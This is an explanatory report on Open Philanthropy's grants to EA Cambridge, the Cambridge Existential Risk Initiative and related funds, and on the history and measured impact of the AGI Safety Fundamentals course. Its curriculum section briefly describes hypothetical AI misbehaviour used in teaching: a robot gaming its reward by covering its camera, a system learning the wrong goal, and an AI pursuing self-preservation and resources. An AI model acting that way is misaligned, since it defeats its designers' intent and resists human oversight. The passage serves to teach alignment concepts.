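# Open Philanthropy's funding of Effective Altruism Cambridge and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, 2021–2023

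## What was EA Cambridge, and why would Open Philanthropy fund a group like it?

Effective Altruism Cambridge (EA Cambridge) is a student and city group in Cambridge, England. In 2021 its organisers started AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading and discussion course on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most intellectual work). The team behind the course founded a separate non-profit, BlueDot Impact, in 2022. Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, supported both EA Cambridge and BlueDot Impact.

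Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. In Open Philanthropy's *New Staff in Operations, Programs, and Research* (2021), Gabriela Romero described effective altruists as people "interested in using logic and evidence to do good in the world". Imperial College Union's *Effective Altruism* page, written for a similar student society in London, lists causes as varied as malaria prevention, an end to factory farming, and protection from pandemics and misaligned AI.

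### The group in Cambridge

Organised effective altruism in Cambridge goes back at least to 2012, when students at St John's College founded an effective altruism society. The college's *St John's Effective Altruists* page names Jamie Bernardi, who later co-founded BlueDot Impact, as the society's president for 2016–17.

EA Cambridge's page on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes a community of both students and non-students (*Effective Altruism Cambridge*). The group ran speaker talks, discussion groups, workshops and research groups, according to its *What We Do*. Newcomers usually met the ideas through an introductory "fellowship", an unpaid reading group that people applied to join. One version was a free six-week programme in which three to seven people did the reading beforehand and met for an hour and a half each week with an experienced facilitator. AGI Safety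 Fundamentals later used much the same format.

Volunteers run most student societies, and few have a paid full-time organiser. The push towards paid staff came from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism groups around the world. CEA made its first round of Community Building Grants in 2018, and its post *EA Community Building Grants* put particular emphasis on groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time, paid organisers. *CEA's 2020 Annual Review* reported that application rounds that year for Cambridge and New York produced three full-time organisers, including Dewi Erwan in Cambridge. CEA thought the grants would probably not have happened without its help in finding people. Cambridge was also one of six universities that piloted CEA's revised introductory fellowship in 2020.

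So the group had a full-time organiser and some experience running structured courses before the AI safety course existed. Erwan later became executive director. By November 2022, when the podcast Hear This Idea interviewed him in *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations*, he had left that post and co-founded BlueDot Impact.

The group also gained a legal entity, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, which was incorporated on 30 September 2021, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for Meridian Impact CIC*, an entry in the UK company register. A CIC, or community interest company, is a UK legal form for businesses that serve a public purpose. This one has no share capital and therefore no shareholders. The company changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC in May 2024, which matches the name of the Meridian Office, the Sidney Street workspace where the group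 held events.

Students continued to help run EA Cambridge alongside paid staff. The group's *Our Committee*, an undated page, lists a community manager and an office director as well as an undergraduate president and other volunteers. At the foot of the page, the group says Open Philanthropy's money made "a significant part" of its work possible, but it doesn't give an amount or identify a grant.

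### Open Philanthropy and the case for capacity building

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches and recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell's *The Relationship Between GiveWell and Coefficient Giving* (2017). Open Philanthropy recommended grants and the money came mainly from Good Ventures, which is why the word "recommended" appears throughout Open Philanthropy's grant records.

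On 18 November 2025, the organisation announced its new name in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion. The new name reflected its wish to advise more donors. It had begun dedicated work with donors other than Good Ventures in earnest only in 2024, so Good Ventures was probably the main source of money for grants made between 2021 and 2023.

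The Open Philanthropy programme that mattered most for Cambridge has had several names. In March 2022 it was the Longtermist EA Movement-Building team. Longtermists think improving the far future should be a priority now. The programme's page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building*, gives an earlier name as "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)". The programme aims to increase the number of people working to prevent global catastrophic risks, which are those that could endanger billions of people. It focuses especially on biosecurity and advanced AI, and funds student organisers, course development, career changes and translation, among other things. As of 2024, Open Philanthropy counted more than 1,080 grants in this area, totalling over $350 million.

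Claire Zabel, who led the team, explained on the EA Forum in March 2022 why it spent so much on recruitment rather than on research into the risks themselves. In her experience, most of the relevant projects were shorter of suitable people than of money, and the available funding had risen substantially. Her team had committed about $17 million in 2019, $26 million in 2020 and $60 million in 2021, and she hoped to double its giving several more times.

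Asya Bergal, who works on the same team, gave the simplest version of the argument in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026). A person can spend a little time on direct work, or spend the same time persuading an equally talented friend to take up that work for life. If the friend is persuaded, the result is nearly a whole extra career of direct work. Bergal noted that the conclusion depends on how good the forgone direct work would have been and how easy it is to change someone else's career.

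A made-up example shows why the second of those conditions matters so much. Suppose one grant pays a researcher for a year, and an equal grant runs a discussion programme for forty students. If the programme leads just one student to spend five years in the field instead of doing something else, it has produced five years of work for the cost of one, before any discount for delay or inexperience. If that student would have entered the field anyway, the programme has produced very little.

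The argument also favours small fields, because one more researcher makes little difference to a discipline that already has a hundred thousand. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the page of a present-day fund for this kind of work, notes that relatively few people study global catastrophic risks or work full-time to prevent them.

A university group with a ready supply of able students fits this reasoning well. Zabel could imagine spending "tens of millions of dollars more" on a list of projects that included drawing suitable people into AI safety research, and she gave EA Cambridge's AGI Safety Fundamentals course as an example. She was describing a hope that depended on hiring the right staff, and she did not promise any of the money to Cambridge.

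The main doubt about such spending is whether anyone can tell if it works. Open Philanthropy's best evidence comes from two surveys. Bergal reported that 60% of the 329 respondents to the 2023 survey named something the team was funding among the four most important influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25%. Five respondents named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals.

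These are large shares, but they come from people who had already entered the field or seemed likely to. For the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, mostly those whose careers its staff and advisers already considered valuable, and 217 answered. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the survey asked about. Such a sample can show that successful people often passed through a student group, but not what fraction of a group's members went on to valuable careers or what the successful ones would have done without it. A count of careers also doesn't measure how much good they do. The survey team gave each respondent a numerical weight for the expected good of their career, but admitted to "profound uncertainty" about both the individuals and the causes they worked on.

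The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) surveyed 145 people from groups that had received ten of its major 2019 grants. It judged that 86 of them had taken significant action based on a good understanding of effective altruism, and estimated that their group's contribution was weak in 64 cases, moderate in 19 and strong in 3. CEA was evaluating its own grants, and respondents were probably keener than the average member. But if most of the benefit comes from a handful of people, as these results suggest, the value of any one group depends heavily on whether it happens to reach one of them.

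Open Philanthropy staff acknowledged much of this. Bergal had no rigorous method for comparing capacity building with direct work, and accepted that capacity building could do harm by misrepresenting ideas, putting off potential allies or empowering the wrong people. She still judged its overall effect to be very positive. Zabel worried about "measurability bias", the temptation to prefer grants that come with impressive figures. She also wrote that her team was spending less time evaluating opportunities, because most of what it wanted to fund seemed likely to meet its standard for funding. That was a defensible use of scarce staff time, but it probably left less of a record for outsiders.

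### How to read a grant record

Open Philanthropy published its grants in an online database, where many entries are only two or three sentences long. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* page reproduces a fuller example. In January 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended £845,790 ("approximately $1,037,061 at the time of conversion") for a programme that trains engineers for AI safety work.

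The grant itself is in pounds, and the dollar figure depends on the exchange rate at the time of conversion, about $1.23 to the pound. According to a note on the entry, the amount "was updated in May 2025", so it may differ from the original award and from the figure in earlier saved copies of the page. The entry gives only a month and year, with no payment schedule, so the recipient may not have received or spent the money in that month.

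The same entry includes the words "This follows our July 2024 support". Such phrases link a grant to an earlier one and are the quickest way to trace a series of grants. The lack of such a phrase is weaker evidence that there was no earlier funding, because the recipient may have received money by another route.

Open Philanthropy's grant record lists EA Cambridge as "Cambridge Effective Altruism", so a search for "EA Cambridge" could miss it. The record gives the grant's purpose as Cambridge AI Safety Labs, a programme of several weeks that would pair students with experienced supervisors. This makes it a project grant rather than general support, which an organisation can spend on rent or salaries as it sees fit.

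### Three routes to a student group

A direct grant is the easiest to find. Open Philanthropy chooses the organisation, and the organisation's name appears in the database.

With regranting, Open Philanthropy gives money to another body, which picks the final recipients. It recommended two grants totalling $4,146,795 to CEA, one such intermediary, for general support and community-building grants. The single entry for both grants does not list the groups CEA went on to fund. Another intermediary was the EA Infrastructure Fund, which drew its money from individual donors and partly from Open Philanthropy. Max Daniel, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues (2021) wrote in the fund's payout report *May-August 2021* that since May of that year it had assessed funding for organisers of groups outside the select locations that CEA's own programme covered. Because the fund pools its donors' money, a grant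 to a particular organiser cannot be traced to one donor, and one can only estimate Open Philanthropy's share of the whole.

To avoid paying twice for the same work, the fund's managers by default did not support organisations that already had an Open Philanthropy grant and planned to apply for another. They allowed exceptions, and individuals with Open Philanthropy funding remained eligible.

The remaining route was the University Organizer Fellowship, through which Open Philanthropy paid individuals directly to run or support student groups, so their wages did not pass through the group's accounts. Its published starting ranges for full-time organisers in the UK were £31,800 to £47,800 a year for undergraduates and £35,800 to £55,900 for others, with part-time organisers receiving a proportion. Organisers could also receive money for group expenses, commonly $2,000 to $40,000 a year.

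This programme began in mid-2022 and replaced a similar one at CEA, as Eli Rose (2024) described in *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*. Open Philanthropy then decided to hand effective altruism groups back to CEA and to stop offering stipends to new undergraduate applicants after 2024, which Rose called a difficult decision. Its surveys had found that stipends made organisers more motivated and led them to work more hours, but also that other students often took a mildly or moderately negative view of the payments.

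Stipends are the hardest of the three to trace to a particular university. Open Philanthropy put the fellowship's grants for 2022 to 2024 into one entry, which gives a total of about $5.9 million and lists more than a hundred universities and local groups. The list includes "Cambridge University" and "University of Cambridge" as separate items, with no sum or organiser's name for either.

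## How much Open Philanthropy money reached EA Cambridge, and what was it for?

Open Philanthropy made one known direct grant to EA Cambridge, of £21,200 (about $25,239), in March 2023. The group received another $250,450 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which Open Philanthropy partly financed. In 2022 and 2023, Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.3 million to a summer research fellowship and a student group that grew out of EA Cambridge. It also paid for some student organising at the University of Cambridge but did not publish the amounts.

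### The direct grant

Open Philanthropy gave the £21,200 for Cambridge AI Safety Labs, the programme of supervised student research. By March 2023 the people who had built the AGI Safety Fundamentals course had already founded BlueDot Impact, so this money did not help create the course. It was a small sum for a programme with staff, equal to about two-thirds of the lowest full-time pay for a UK student organiser under Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship.

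The grant record describes a plan. There appears to be no published account of how many students took part, what they worked on or what they produced.

AI Safety Hub Labs, which is easily confused with the Cambridge programme because their names are so similar, did publish results. AI Safety Hub, a separate organisation, ran it for twelve weeks in the summer of 2023, with groups of three to five early-career people each working on a project under a more senior researcher. *Five projects from AI Safety Hub Labs 2023* (2023) reports that workshops had already accepted papers from three of the groups. These results give some idea of what a short supervised project can produce, but they are not evidence about the Cambridge programme.

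Good Ventures' copy of the Cambridge grant record lists the grant under growing the effective altruism community, while Open Philanthropy's version refers to the community of people working on global catastrophic risks. The main aim was to bring students into a field, and any research they finished was secondary.

No other Open Philanthropy grant is known to name EA Cambridge as its recipient. But on its website, the group thanks Open Philanthropy for supporting a significant part of its work, which seems an odd description of £21,200 for a single programme. The group was probably also referring to other money, such as its grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund.

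### Grants from the pooled funds

The EA Infrastructure Fund's support began in the summer of 2021 with $50,450 for ten research fellows, or about $5,000 per fellow. They spent eight weeks in Cambridge studying existential risks, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. The Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative (CERI), then a project within EA Cambridge, ran the fellowship.

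The fund's managers had been impressed by similar summer programmes at CEA and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford. Daniel and colleagues explained that the managers thought such programmes helped people learn the ideas and find out whether research suited them. Buck Shlegeris, the manager who assessed the grant, later judged from survey data and his "rough sense of the fellows" that the fellowship had gone well, but he gave no figures.

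A much larger grant followed between September and December 2021, when the fund gave $200,000 to Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, the group's new legal entity. Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) write in *September-December 2021* that the money was for office space, facilitators for the group's fellowships, and several full-time employees to work on movement-building projects, but they do not divide the total between rent and wages.

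Shlegeris assessed this application with Emma Williamson, the assistant fund manager. He thought AGI Safety Fundamentals had been very valuable and that the people running EA Cambridge seemed "energetic, enterprising, and competent", so he was very excited to see them try more things. He named no specific new project and set no public target, so it is hard to check whether the $200,000 achieved what he hoped.

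The grant was large for a university group. It was the fourth-largest in the published list for that round and about 8% of the total. By comparison, the fund gave the effective altruism group at University College London $20,247 for an autumn term, and the one at Durham $12,387 for forty weeks of a part-time organiser. Daniel and colleagues listed Cambridge separately from the ordinary grants for group organisers, alongside bodies such as the Global Challenges Project, which supported student groups at several universities. The managers seem to have regarded EA Cambridge as a small organisation with its own staff and programmes.

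In this period, the fund approved 78.5% of the applications it assessed in full, compared with just under 71% in the four-month periods before and after. The managers suspected that the rate was high mostly because an unusually large share came from university groups, whose applications tended to succeed.

EA Cambridge still ran AGI Safety Fundamentals in late 2021, and the grant covered facilitators for its fellowships, so some of the money probably supported the course. No public breakdown shows how much. The grant is the closest known thing to Open Philanthropy support for the course before BlueDot Impact existed, though Open Philanthropy was only one of the fund's donors.

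The Animal Welfare Fund, which like the EA Infrastructure Fund is part of EA Funds, gave a further $130,000 in the spring of 2022 for a year's work on alternative proteins, which are substitutes for conventional meat and other animal products. The grant covered salaries for staff and facilitators on a new Alternative Protein Fundamentals Program, according to *March - April 2022* (Greig, Beck and colleagues, 2022).

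The Animal Welfare Fund's managers saw a reasonable chance that the programme would lead people to spend more years on alternative protein research, which might reduce factory farming. They also valued EA Cambridge's openness. The group had published a retrospective on its summer 2021 AGI Safety Fundamentals course, which had a similar structure, so others would probably learn from the new programme even if it failed. But elsewhere in the same report, Greig and the other managers were somewhat sceptical about meat grown from cells, which faced serious obstacles to large-scale production.

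There isn't enough evidence to count this $130,000 as Open Philanthropy money. The Open Philanthropy grants to EA Funds described below were for the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, and none mentions the Animal Welfare Fund.

### Open Philanthropy's share of the pooled money

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $500,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund, paid through CEA. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting Support* (2022) records two grants in February 2022, totalling $7,783,000 over two years, for the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It does not list how much each fund received. In September 2022 Open Philanthropy added $4,929,000 for the EA Infrastructure Fund alone.

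The two funds then shared another $3,150,000, probably in May 2023, including $150,000 that Good Ventures set aside for operating expenses. They shared $5,026,513 more in December 2023, part of it also for operations, according to Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds — Regranting and Operations Support (December 2023)* (2023). These grants total more than $21 million, but only $5,429,000 was clearly for the EA Infrastructure Fund alone.

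Most of this money arrived too late to have funded the known grants to Cambridge. In April 2021 the EA Infrastructure Fund held about $2.3 million, according to EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). The fund awarded the $50,450 for summer fellows before Open Philanthropy's first $500,000 arrived, so other donors almost certainly paid for that grant.

The $200,000 is harder to attribute because the fund was running short of money when it made the award. In November 2021, its managers expected to give away more than $5 million that year, over 2.7 times the 2020 total. But donations fell to $1.4 million between January and November, from $1.7 million in the same months of 2020. Daniel and colleagues reported that the fund had "functionally spent down" its money and was waiting to hear about a larger grant from Open Philanthropy.

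If the fund spent all of the first $500,000 between September and December 2021, Open Philanthropy supplied about a fifth of the $2,445,941 awarded in that round. If each grant also drew on every donor's money in the same proportion, about $41,000 of Cambridge's $200,000 would have come from Open Philanthropy. But the fund may have kept some of the $500,000 for later, or paid part of the Cambridge grant out of the much larger sum that arrived in February.

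The public accounts don't show whether EA Cambridge would have received the same grant without Open Philanthropy. A fund with less money would presumably have turned down its weakest applications, and Shlegeris was very keen on Cambridge. If so, other donors would have paid for EA Cambridge anyway, and Open Philanthropy's $500,000 let the fund support less promising projects elsewhere. But the managers may have felt able to approve such a large grant only because they expected Open Philanthropy to refill the fund, in which case Open Philanthropy would deserve credit for much more than $41,000.

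The managers suggested that donors worried about their gifts merely replacing Open Philanthropy's money might want to wait for the outcome of the larger application. The funding sources became even harder to separate in 2023, when Open Philanthropy offered to match other people's donations to the fund up to $3.5 million. By 21 December donors had secured $1.3 million of that, according to *EA Funds organisational update Open Philanthropy matching* (2023).

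The fund's default rule against supporting Open Philanthropy's continuing grantees is another clue about Cambridge. The fund's managers feared that an organisation funded by both could end up with more money than Open Philanthropy had deliberately chosen to give it. They could make an exception for an urgent opportunity or for a purpose that Open Philanthropy's grant did not cover.

They published this rule in November 2021, during the same round as EA Cambridge's $200,000 grant. Unless they made an exception or had already approved the grant, EA Cambridge was probably not relying on repeated direct grants from Open Philanthropy then. That fits with there being no known direct grant before 2023.

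### The summer fellowship becomes independent

After the CERI fellowship's first summer, Open Philanthropy began funding it directly, recommending $509,543 in March 2022 for a summer research programme in Cambridge. This was ten times what the EA Infrastructure Fund had given the year before, although the earlier grant was only to pay fellows and the new one supported the whole programme. CERI received the money through a call for outreach projects that would bring more people into work on the long-term future. As with AI Safety Labs, Open Philanthropy funded student research mainly to recruit people.

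The fellowship later separated from CERI and became the Existential Risk Alliance, now called ERA. In January 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £815,760 (about $1,014,116) for its next Cambridge fellowship. After an update in April 2025, the figure is 19% lower, at £661,720 (about $822,620), according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)* (2023). Neither funder gave a reason, but ERA may have spent less than it planned.

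The EA Forum's wiki entry on ERA gives higher totals for Open Philanthropy's support. Its total as of July 2022 is nearly $750,000, some $240,000 more than the grant now on record. Its total as of December 2023 is about $1,750,000, roughly $226,000 more than the March 2022 grant and the original January 2023 grant combined. The two gaps are similar enough that they probably have the same cause. Open Philanthropy may have first listed a larger grant for 2022 and later reduced it, as it did with the 2023 grant, but this is a guess because the 2022 record has no note of a revision.

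CERI itself continued as a student group. In December 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended £39,270 ($50,006) for its expenses, then cut the grant to £24,551 (about $31,263) in September 2025. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative — Student Group Expenses* (2023) still shows $50,006 at the top and gives the lower figure only in the text below, so adding up the headline amounts overstates this grant by nearly $19,000.

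The three grants that Open Philanthropy made to CERI and ERA in 2022 and 2023 total $1,363,426 at their current values, more than fifty times the direct grant to EA Cambridge. ERA received another £809,000 (about $1,015,101) in January 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance* (2024). All these grants count as spending on the wider community that EA Cambridge helped to create. But Open Philanthropy named CERI and ERA as the recipients, and there is no sign that EA Cambridge could spend the money on its own staff or courses.

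### Payments with no Cambridge figure

The University Organizer Fellowship almost certainly paid for organising in Cambridge. Cambridge appears under two versions of its name in Open Philanthropy's list of places it supported, but so do Durham and Manchester, so the repetition is probably due to careless record-keeping across separate grants.

It is less clear whether any of this money went to EA Cambridge organisers. The fellowship was open to people running groups on effective altruism, longtermism, rationality or a single cause, so an organiser at CERI or a student AI safety group could also have qualified. Groups could also ask Open Philanthropy to cover expenses without anyone taking a fellowship.

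If the programme's money were split evenly among the list's 120 or so entries, each would get about $48,000, and the two Cambridge entries would get about $96,000 together. This only indicates the likely scale, because pay depended on an organiser's hours and experience.

Open Philanthropy also helped to finance CEA, which made community-building grants and ran a separate scheme, open to all effective altruism groups, for costs such as room bookings, advertising and food. No figure is available for what EA Cambridge received from either the grants or the scheme.

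### The grants side by side

The table lists money for Cambridge groups and organisers first, then Open Philanthropy's grants to the pooled funds. Adding the two parts could count the same dollars twice. A dash means no known revision.

| Funder | Recipient | Purpose | Date | Original amount | Revised amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA Infrastructure Fund | EA Cambridge | Ten summer research fellows | May–August 2021 | $50,450 | – |
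| EA Infrastructure Fund | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Office, facilitators and full-time staff | September–December 2021 | $200,000 | – |
| Animal Welfare Fund | Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Alternative protein programme | March–April 2022 | $130,000 | – |
| Open Philanthropy | Cambridge Effective Altruism | Cambridge AI Safety Labs | March 2023 | £21,200 ($25,239) | – |
| Open Philanthropy | CERI | Summer research programme | March 2022 | $509,543 | – |
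| Open Philanthropy | ERA | Cambridge fellowship | January 2023 | £815,760 ($1,014,116) | £661,720 ($822,620) |
| Open Philanthropy | CERI | Student group expenses | December 2023 | £39,270 ($50,006) | £24,551 ($31,263) |
| Open Philanthropy | University Organizer Fellowship, all locations | Student group organising | 2022–2024 | $5,873,322; Cambridge share unknown | – |
| Open Philanthropy | EA Infrastructure Fund | Regranting | October 2021 | $500,000 | – |
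| Open Philanthropy | EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | Regranting | February 2022 | $7,783,000 | – |
| Open Philanthropy | EA Infrastructure Fund | Regranting | September 2022 | $4,929,000 | – |
| Open Philanthropy | EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | Regranting and operations | Probably May 2023 | $3,150,000 | – |
| Open Philanthropy | EA Infrastructure Fund and Long-Term Future Fund | Regranting and operations | December 2023 | $5,026,513 | – |

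## How did EA Cambridge create the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and did it work?

The course began as a fix for a struggling reading group. In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a casual group, run by Jamie Bernardi, that met to discuss a paper or blog post. It was unclear whether newcomers needed to know machine learning, the methods by which computers learn from data. Many turned up, couldn't follow the conversation and didn't come back. The experienced members got little out of it either, because they kept explaining the same basic ideas to newcomers.

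In November 2020 Dewi Erwan discussed the problem with Richard Ngo, a Cambridge PhD student who had been a research engineer at DeepMind. Ngo offered to put together a curriculum that would introduce the subject in a sensible order. As Bernardi remembers it, they only meant to prepare people to join the reading group.

Beginners elsewhere had similar trouble. According to Bernardi, they were usually told to read everything on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work, and to talk to researchers. The forum was a long, unsorted list of posts, and the conversations took up researchers' time and put off people who were afraid of looking foolish. A reader of Bernardi's account objected that several organisations had published reading guides by 2017. So beginners could find reading lists if they knew where to look, but they had no deadline for finishing the readings and nobody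 to discuss them with.

An earlier attempt at an AI safety course, RAISE, had failed. Its organiser compared the two projects in November 2021 and concluded that the main difference was how they got their teaching materials, rather than money or senior staff. RAISE had tried to write its own, while Ngo mostly chose existing material, which was far less work. Ngo said that the course took its format from effective altruism's university programmes, and that there had been no time to write much new material.

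### The pilot and the summer round

Erwan and Ngo tested the first version from January to March 2021 on ten leaders of AI safety groups from around the world. Ngo led one cohort of five for seven weeks, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger led another. The organisers also hoped that these ten people would facilitate later rounds.

Ngo then revised the curriculum heavily, and EA Cambridge opened applications for an online round in late May. Erwan expected about 50 applicants and got several times as many, perhaps partly because so many people were under lockdown. Erwan gave the total as 268 in one place and 258 in another, and Bernardi later remembered 230. The organisers accepted 168 people, between 63% and 73% of applicants depending on the figure used.

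The organisers tried to group people of similar background, to avoid repeating the reading group's mistake. They ranked everyone by knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, then split the list into batches of 15 participants and three facilitators. Within each batch, they used a program to look for three weekly times, each suiting a separate cohort of five participants and one facilitator.

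There were 28 facilitators, five of whom led two cohorts, for a total of 33 cohorts of about five people. Most were not experts. Erwan rated 11 as having a computer science undergraduate's knowledge of machine learning and only four as being at PhD or professional level. All had some background in AI safety, and the organisers offered them an hour's training, which included role-playing a difficult discussion.

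The round started in mid-July with a talk by Ngo on machine learning for those who needed it. Each week for the next seven weeks, participants read for about two hours and met online for an hour and a half. They could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a project of their own. Researchers also gave five talks, which drew about 30 people each.

### What the participants read

The first half of the course covered why advanced AI might be dangerous, and the second half mostly covered technical proposals for making it safe. In the version Ngo published in late 2021, participants began with what artificial general intelligence might be and when it might arrive. They then studied how it could cause a catastrophe, ways of training AI with human feedback, and attempts to understand what happens inside neural networks. The last week of readings was on AI governance, meaning the laws, policies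 and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

The second week, "Goals and misalignment", gives a good idea of the level. It had four core readings, which Ngo expected to take just under two hours:

- An article by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues collects cases where AI systems scored well on the goal they were given without doing what their designers wanted. A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera sees no dirt, for instance, could do very well by covering the camera. The difficulty of specifying the right reward is known as the problem of outer alignment.
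- Hubinger and colleagues argue that a system could learn the wrong goal even from the right reward, which is the problem of inner alignment. If the robot only ever trained in houses with dirty kitchens, it might learn to scrub kitchens instead of learning to remove dirt, and nobody would notice until it ignored a filthy carpet.
- A chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* argues that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, since both help with most goals.
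- Part of a report by Joe Carlsmith explains why people might build AI systems that pursue goals in the first place.

Ngo added the Carlsmith reading after someone from the pilot round pointed out that the required readings for that week all assumed an advanced AI would have large-scale goals. This person had not realised until the pilot that anyone could doubt that assumption. Ngo agreed with the criticism and changed the list within the discussion thread.

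The course still leaned towards concern about AI, since its purpose was to introduce the arguments for worrying. Erwan wondered afterwards whether a separate programme should weigh the arguments for and against. In the survey after the summer round, 42% of respondents said they had become more concerned about AI risk and 5% less concerned. The choice of readings probably explains some of this shift.

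### Did the summer round change people's careers?

About 120 of the 168 participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, which is good for a free online course. By mid-November, 83 had filled in the feedback form. On average they put their chance of pursuing a career in AI safety at 68.0%, up from 57.5% before the course.

That is a rise of 10.5 percentage points, but only half of the participants answered. People who dropped out were probably less likely to answer and less likely to have become keener on the subject. If the course made no difference to the 85 who didn't answer, the average rise across all participants was about 5 points. If those 85 became about 10 points less likely to enter the field, there was no overall rise. That seems unlikely, but the survey can't rule it out.

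Respondents also gave both figures after the course, so the "before" figure relies on memory. Erwan chose this deliberately, because applicants have an incentive to exaggerate their interest to get in. That's a fair worry, but someone who has just enjoyed seven weeks of discussion may underestimate how interested they were to begin with, especially when the form asks for both numbers together and the organisers obviously hope to see an increase.

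The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. People who apply for a course on AI safety are already interested in it, and some would have become more committed over the same months without the course. The 90 or so applicants the organisers turned down were a possible comparison group. Erwan thought the organisers' decisions had been inconsistent and that they had probably rejected many good people. That would have made the rejected applicants more similar to the people who got in, and so more useful for comparison. There are no published figures on what the rejected applicants did next.

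Career intentions are also an awkward measure of success. One participant, who had been considering AI safety for five years, decided during the course that it wasn't the right career. That was probably good for the participant, but it lowers the average.

The other feedback was mostly favourable. Respondents rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 8.5 out of 10 and their facilitators at 8.4. They rated the exercises 5.7, largely because facilitators didn't bring them up in the discussions, so people skipped them. Fifteen of the 28 facilitators answered a separate survey and guessed that, on average, 1.5 people in each cohort were at least 80% likely to go into AI safety.

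It was less clear where those people would work. Erwan wanted the next round to tell participants that AI safety would not suit all of them, "given the limited job opportunities", and thought many might do more good in other fields. But most people finishing the course seem to have wanted a job soon. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that the vast majority of 61 respondents to an AGI Safety Fundamentals survey planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship next, while only two said they would seek funding.

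### What the organisers got wrong

Erwan published a long list of the round's mistakes. The most important was running it without a proper team, which Erwan thought had caused many of the others. The application form asked vague, open questions, so some people wrote at length and others wrote a single sentence. The organisers probably rejected good candidates for being brief. The scheduling website barely worked for people in India, and it confused others about which day they were choosing.

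The course had only two social events, with about ten people at each, although many participants said meeting others was one of the best things about it. The organisers didn't explain the projects properly until around the sixth week. A talk on how research projects lead to real-world results came near the end of the project period, too late to help most people choose a project. Some cohorts thrived while others dwindled to almost nothing, and Erwan thought the organisers should have stepped in sooner when people missed sessions.

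### The 2022 round

The next round ran from January to March 2022. *Contribute by facilitating the AGI Safety Fundamentals*, the organisers' call for facilitators, says Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC ran it. Participants could choose between technical alignment and governance tracks. The previous summer, the governance cohorts' readings had differed only in the last three weeks. *AI Governance Course* describes the new governance track as an 11-week online course. Organisers from the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative designed its curriculum with Ngo.

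Sources differ on the size of this round. BlueDot Impact's *About us* gives 400 participants. Jamie Bernardi (2022), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals programme is contracting a low-code engineer*, put the number at 520. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers. That report covers only the alignment course, so Bernardi's 520 probably includes the governance track.

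EA Cambridge offered each facilitator £800 for about four hours a week over eight weeks, or £25 an hour. Facilitators could turn the money down or give it to EA Cambridge or EA Funds. Assuming five participants and one stipend per cohort, stipends would have cost £160 per participant, or at most £64,000 for 400 participants. The $200,000 grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund a few months earlier, which was partly for facilitators, could have covered this comfortably.

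BlueDot Impact puts the total cost of the alignment course, including stipends, at roughly £440 per student, or about £150,000 overall if "student" means everyone who was offered a place. Much of the cost beyond stipends was probably staff time. Two people spent two weeks assessing applications, and one person then worked full-time on logistics for three months. Even with the stipend, the organisers struggled to find enough good facilitators and sent last-minute messages to people they knew.

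BlueDot Impact later tried to find out what had happened to these students by comparing each person's application with whatever its staff could find online and by sending out a survey in January 2024. The staff judged that 18 of the 342 had been working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 were now doing so roughly full-time. Of the additional 105 people, 85 had already wanted to work in the field when they applied. The other 20 had been planning something else or had no plans, and BlueDot Impact believes most of them would not be in AI safety without the course.

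This is much better evidence than the 2021 survey because it counts what people did, and most of it doesn't depend on who answered a form. But it doesn't show how much the course contributed. AI safety grew quickly between 2022 and 2024, so people who already wanted to join had more chances. There is no matching count for the 108 applicants who didn't get a place. The organisers also had no reliable attendance records for 2022, so some of the 123 may have barely taken part.

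The figure of 20 is the most useful, although it is the organisers' own judgement. If it is right, the course cost about £7,500 for each extra person in the field, not counting any help it gave the other 85. If the true number was 5, the cost was about £30,000 each, which is still less than a year's pay for one full-time student organiser.

Asya Bergal says that Ryan Kidd took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course and then joined the pilot of MATS, a research training programme he now helps to lead. Jamie Bernardi listed alumni who had become researchers or joined further training programmes. By August 2022, Open Philanthropy's movement-building team, which funded this kind of work, had made job offers to two people it found through the course's database of participants, and hired one.

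### Two early objections

Some people in AI safety who had taught themselves from papers and blog posts doubted that the course was a good idea, because they believed anyone serious could do the same. Bernardi accepted that people who taught themselves were likely to make good researchers, and that graduates of the course had few places to go next. But Bernardi argued that talented people have many other uses for their time and might never find the best material without a course, and that a growing field would need more people than the few willing to work everything out alone.

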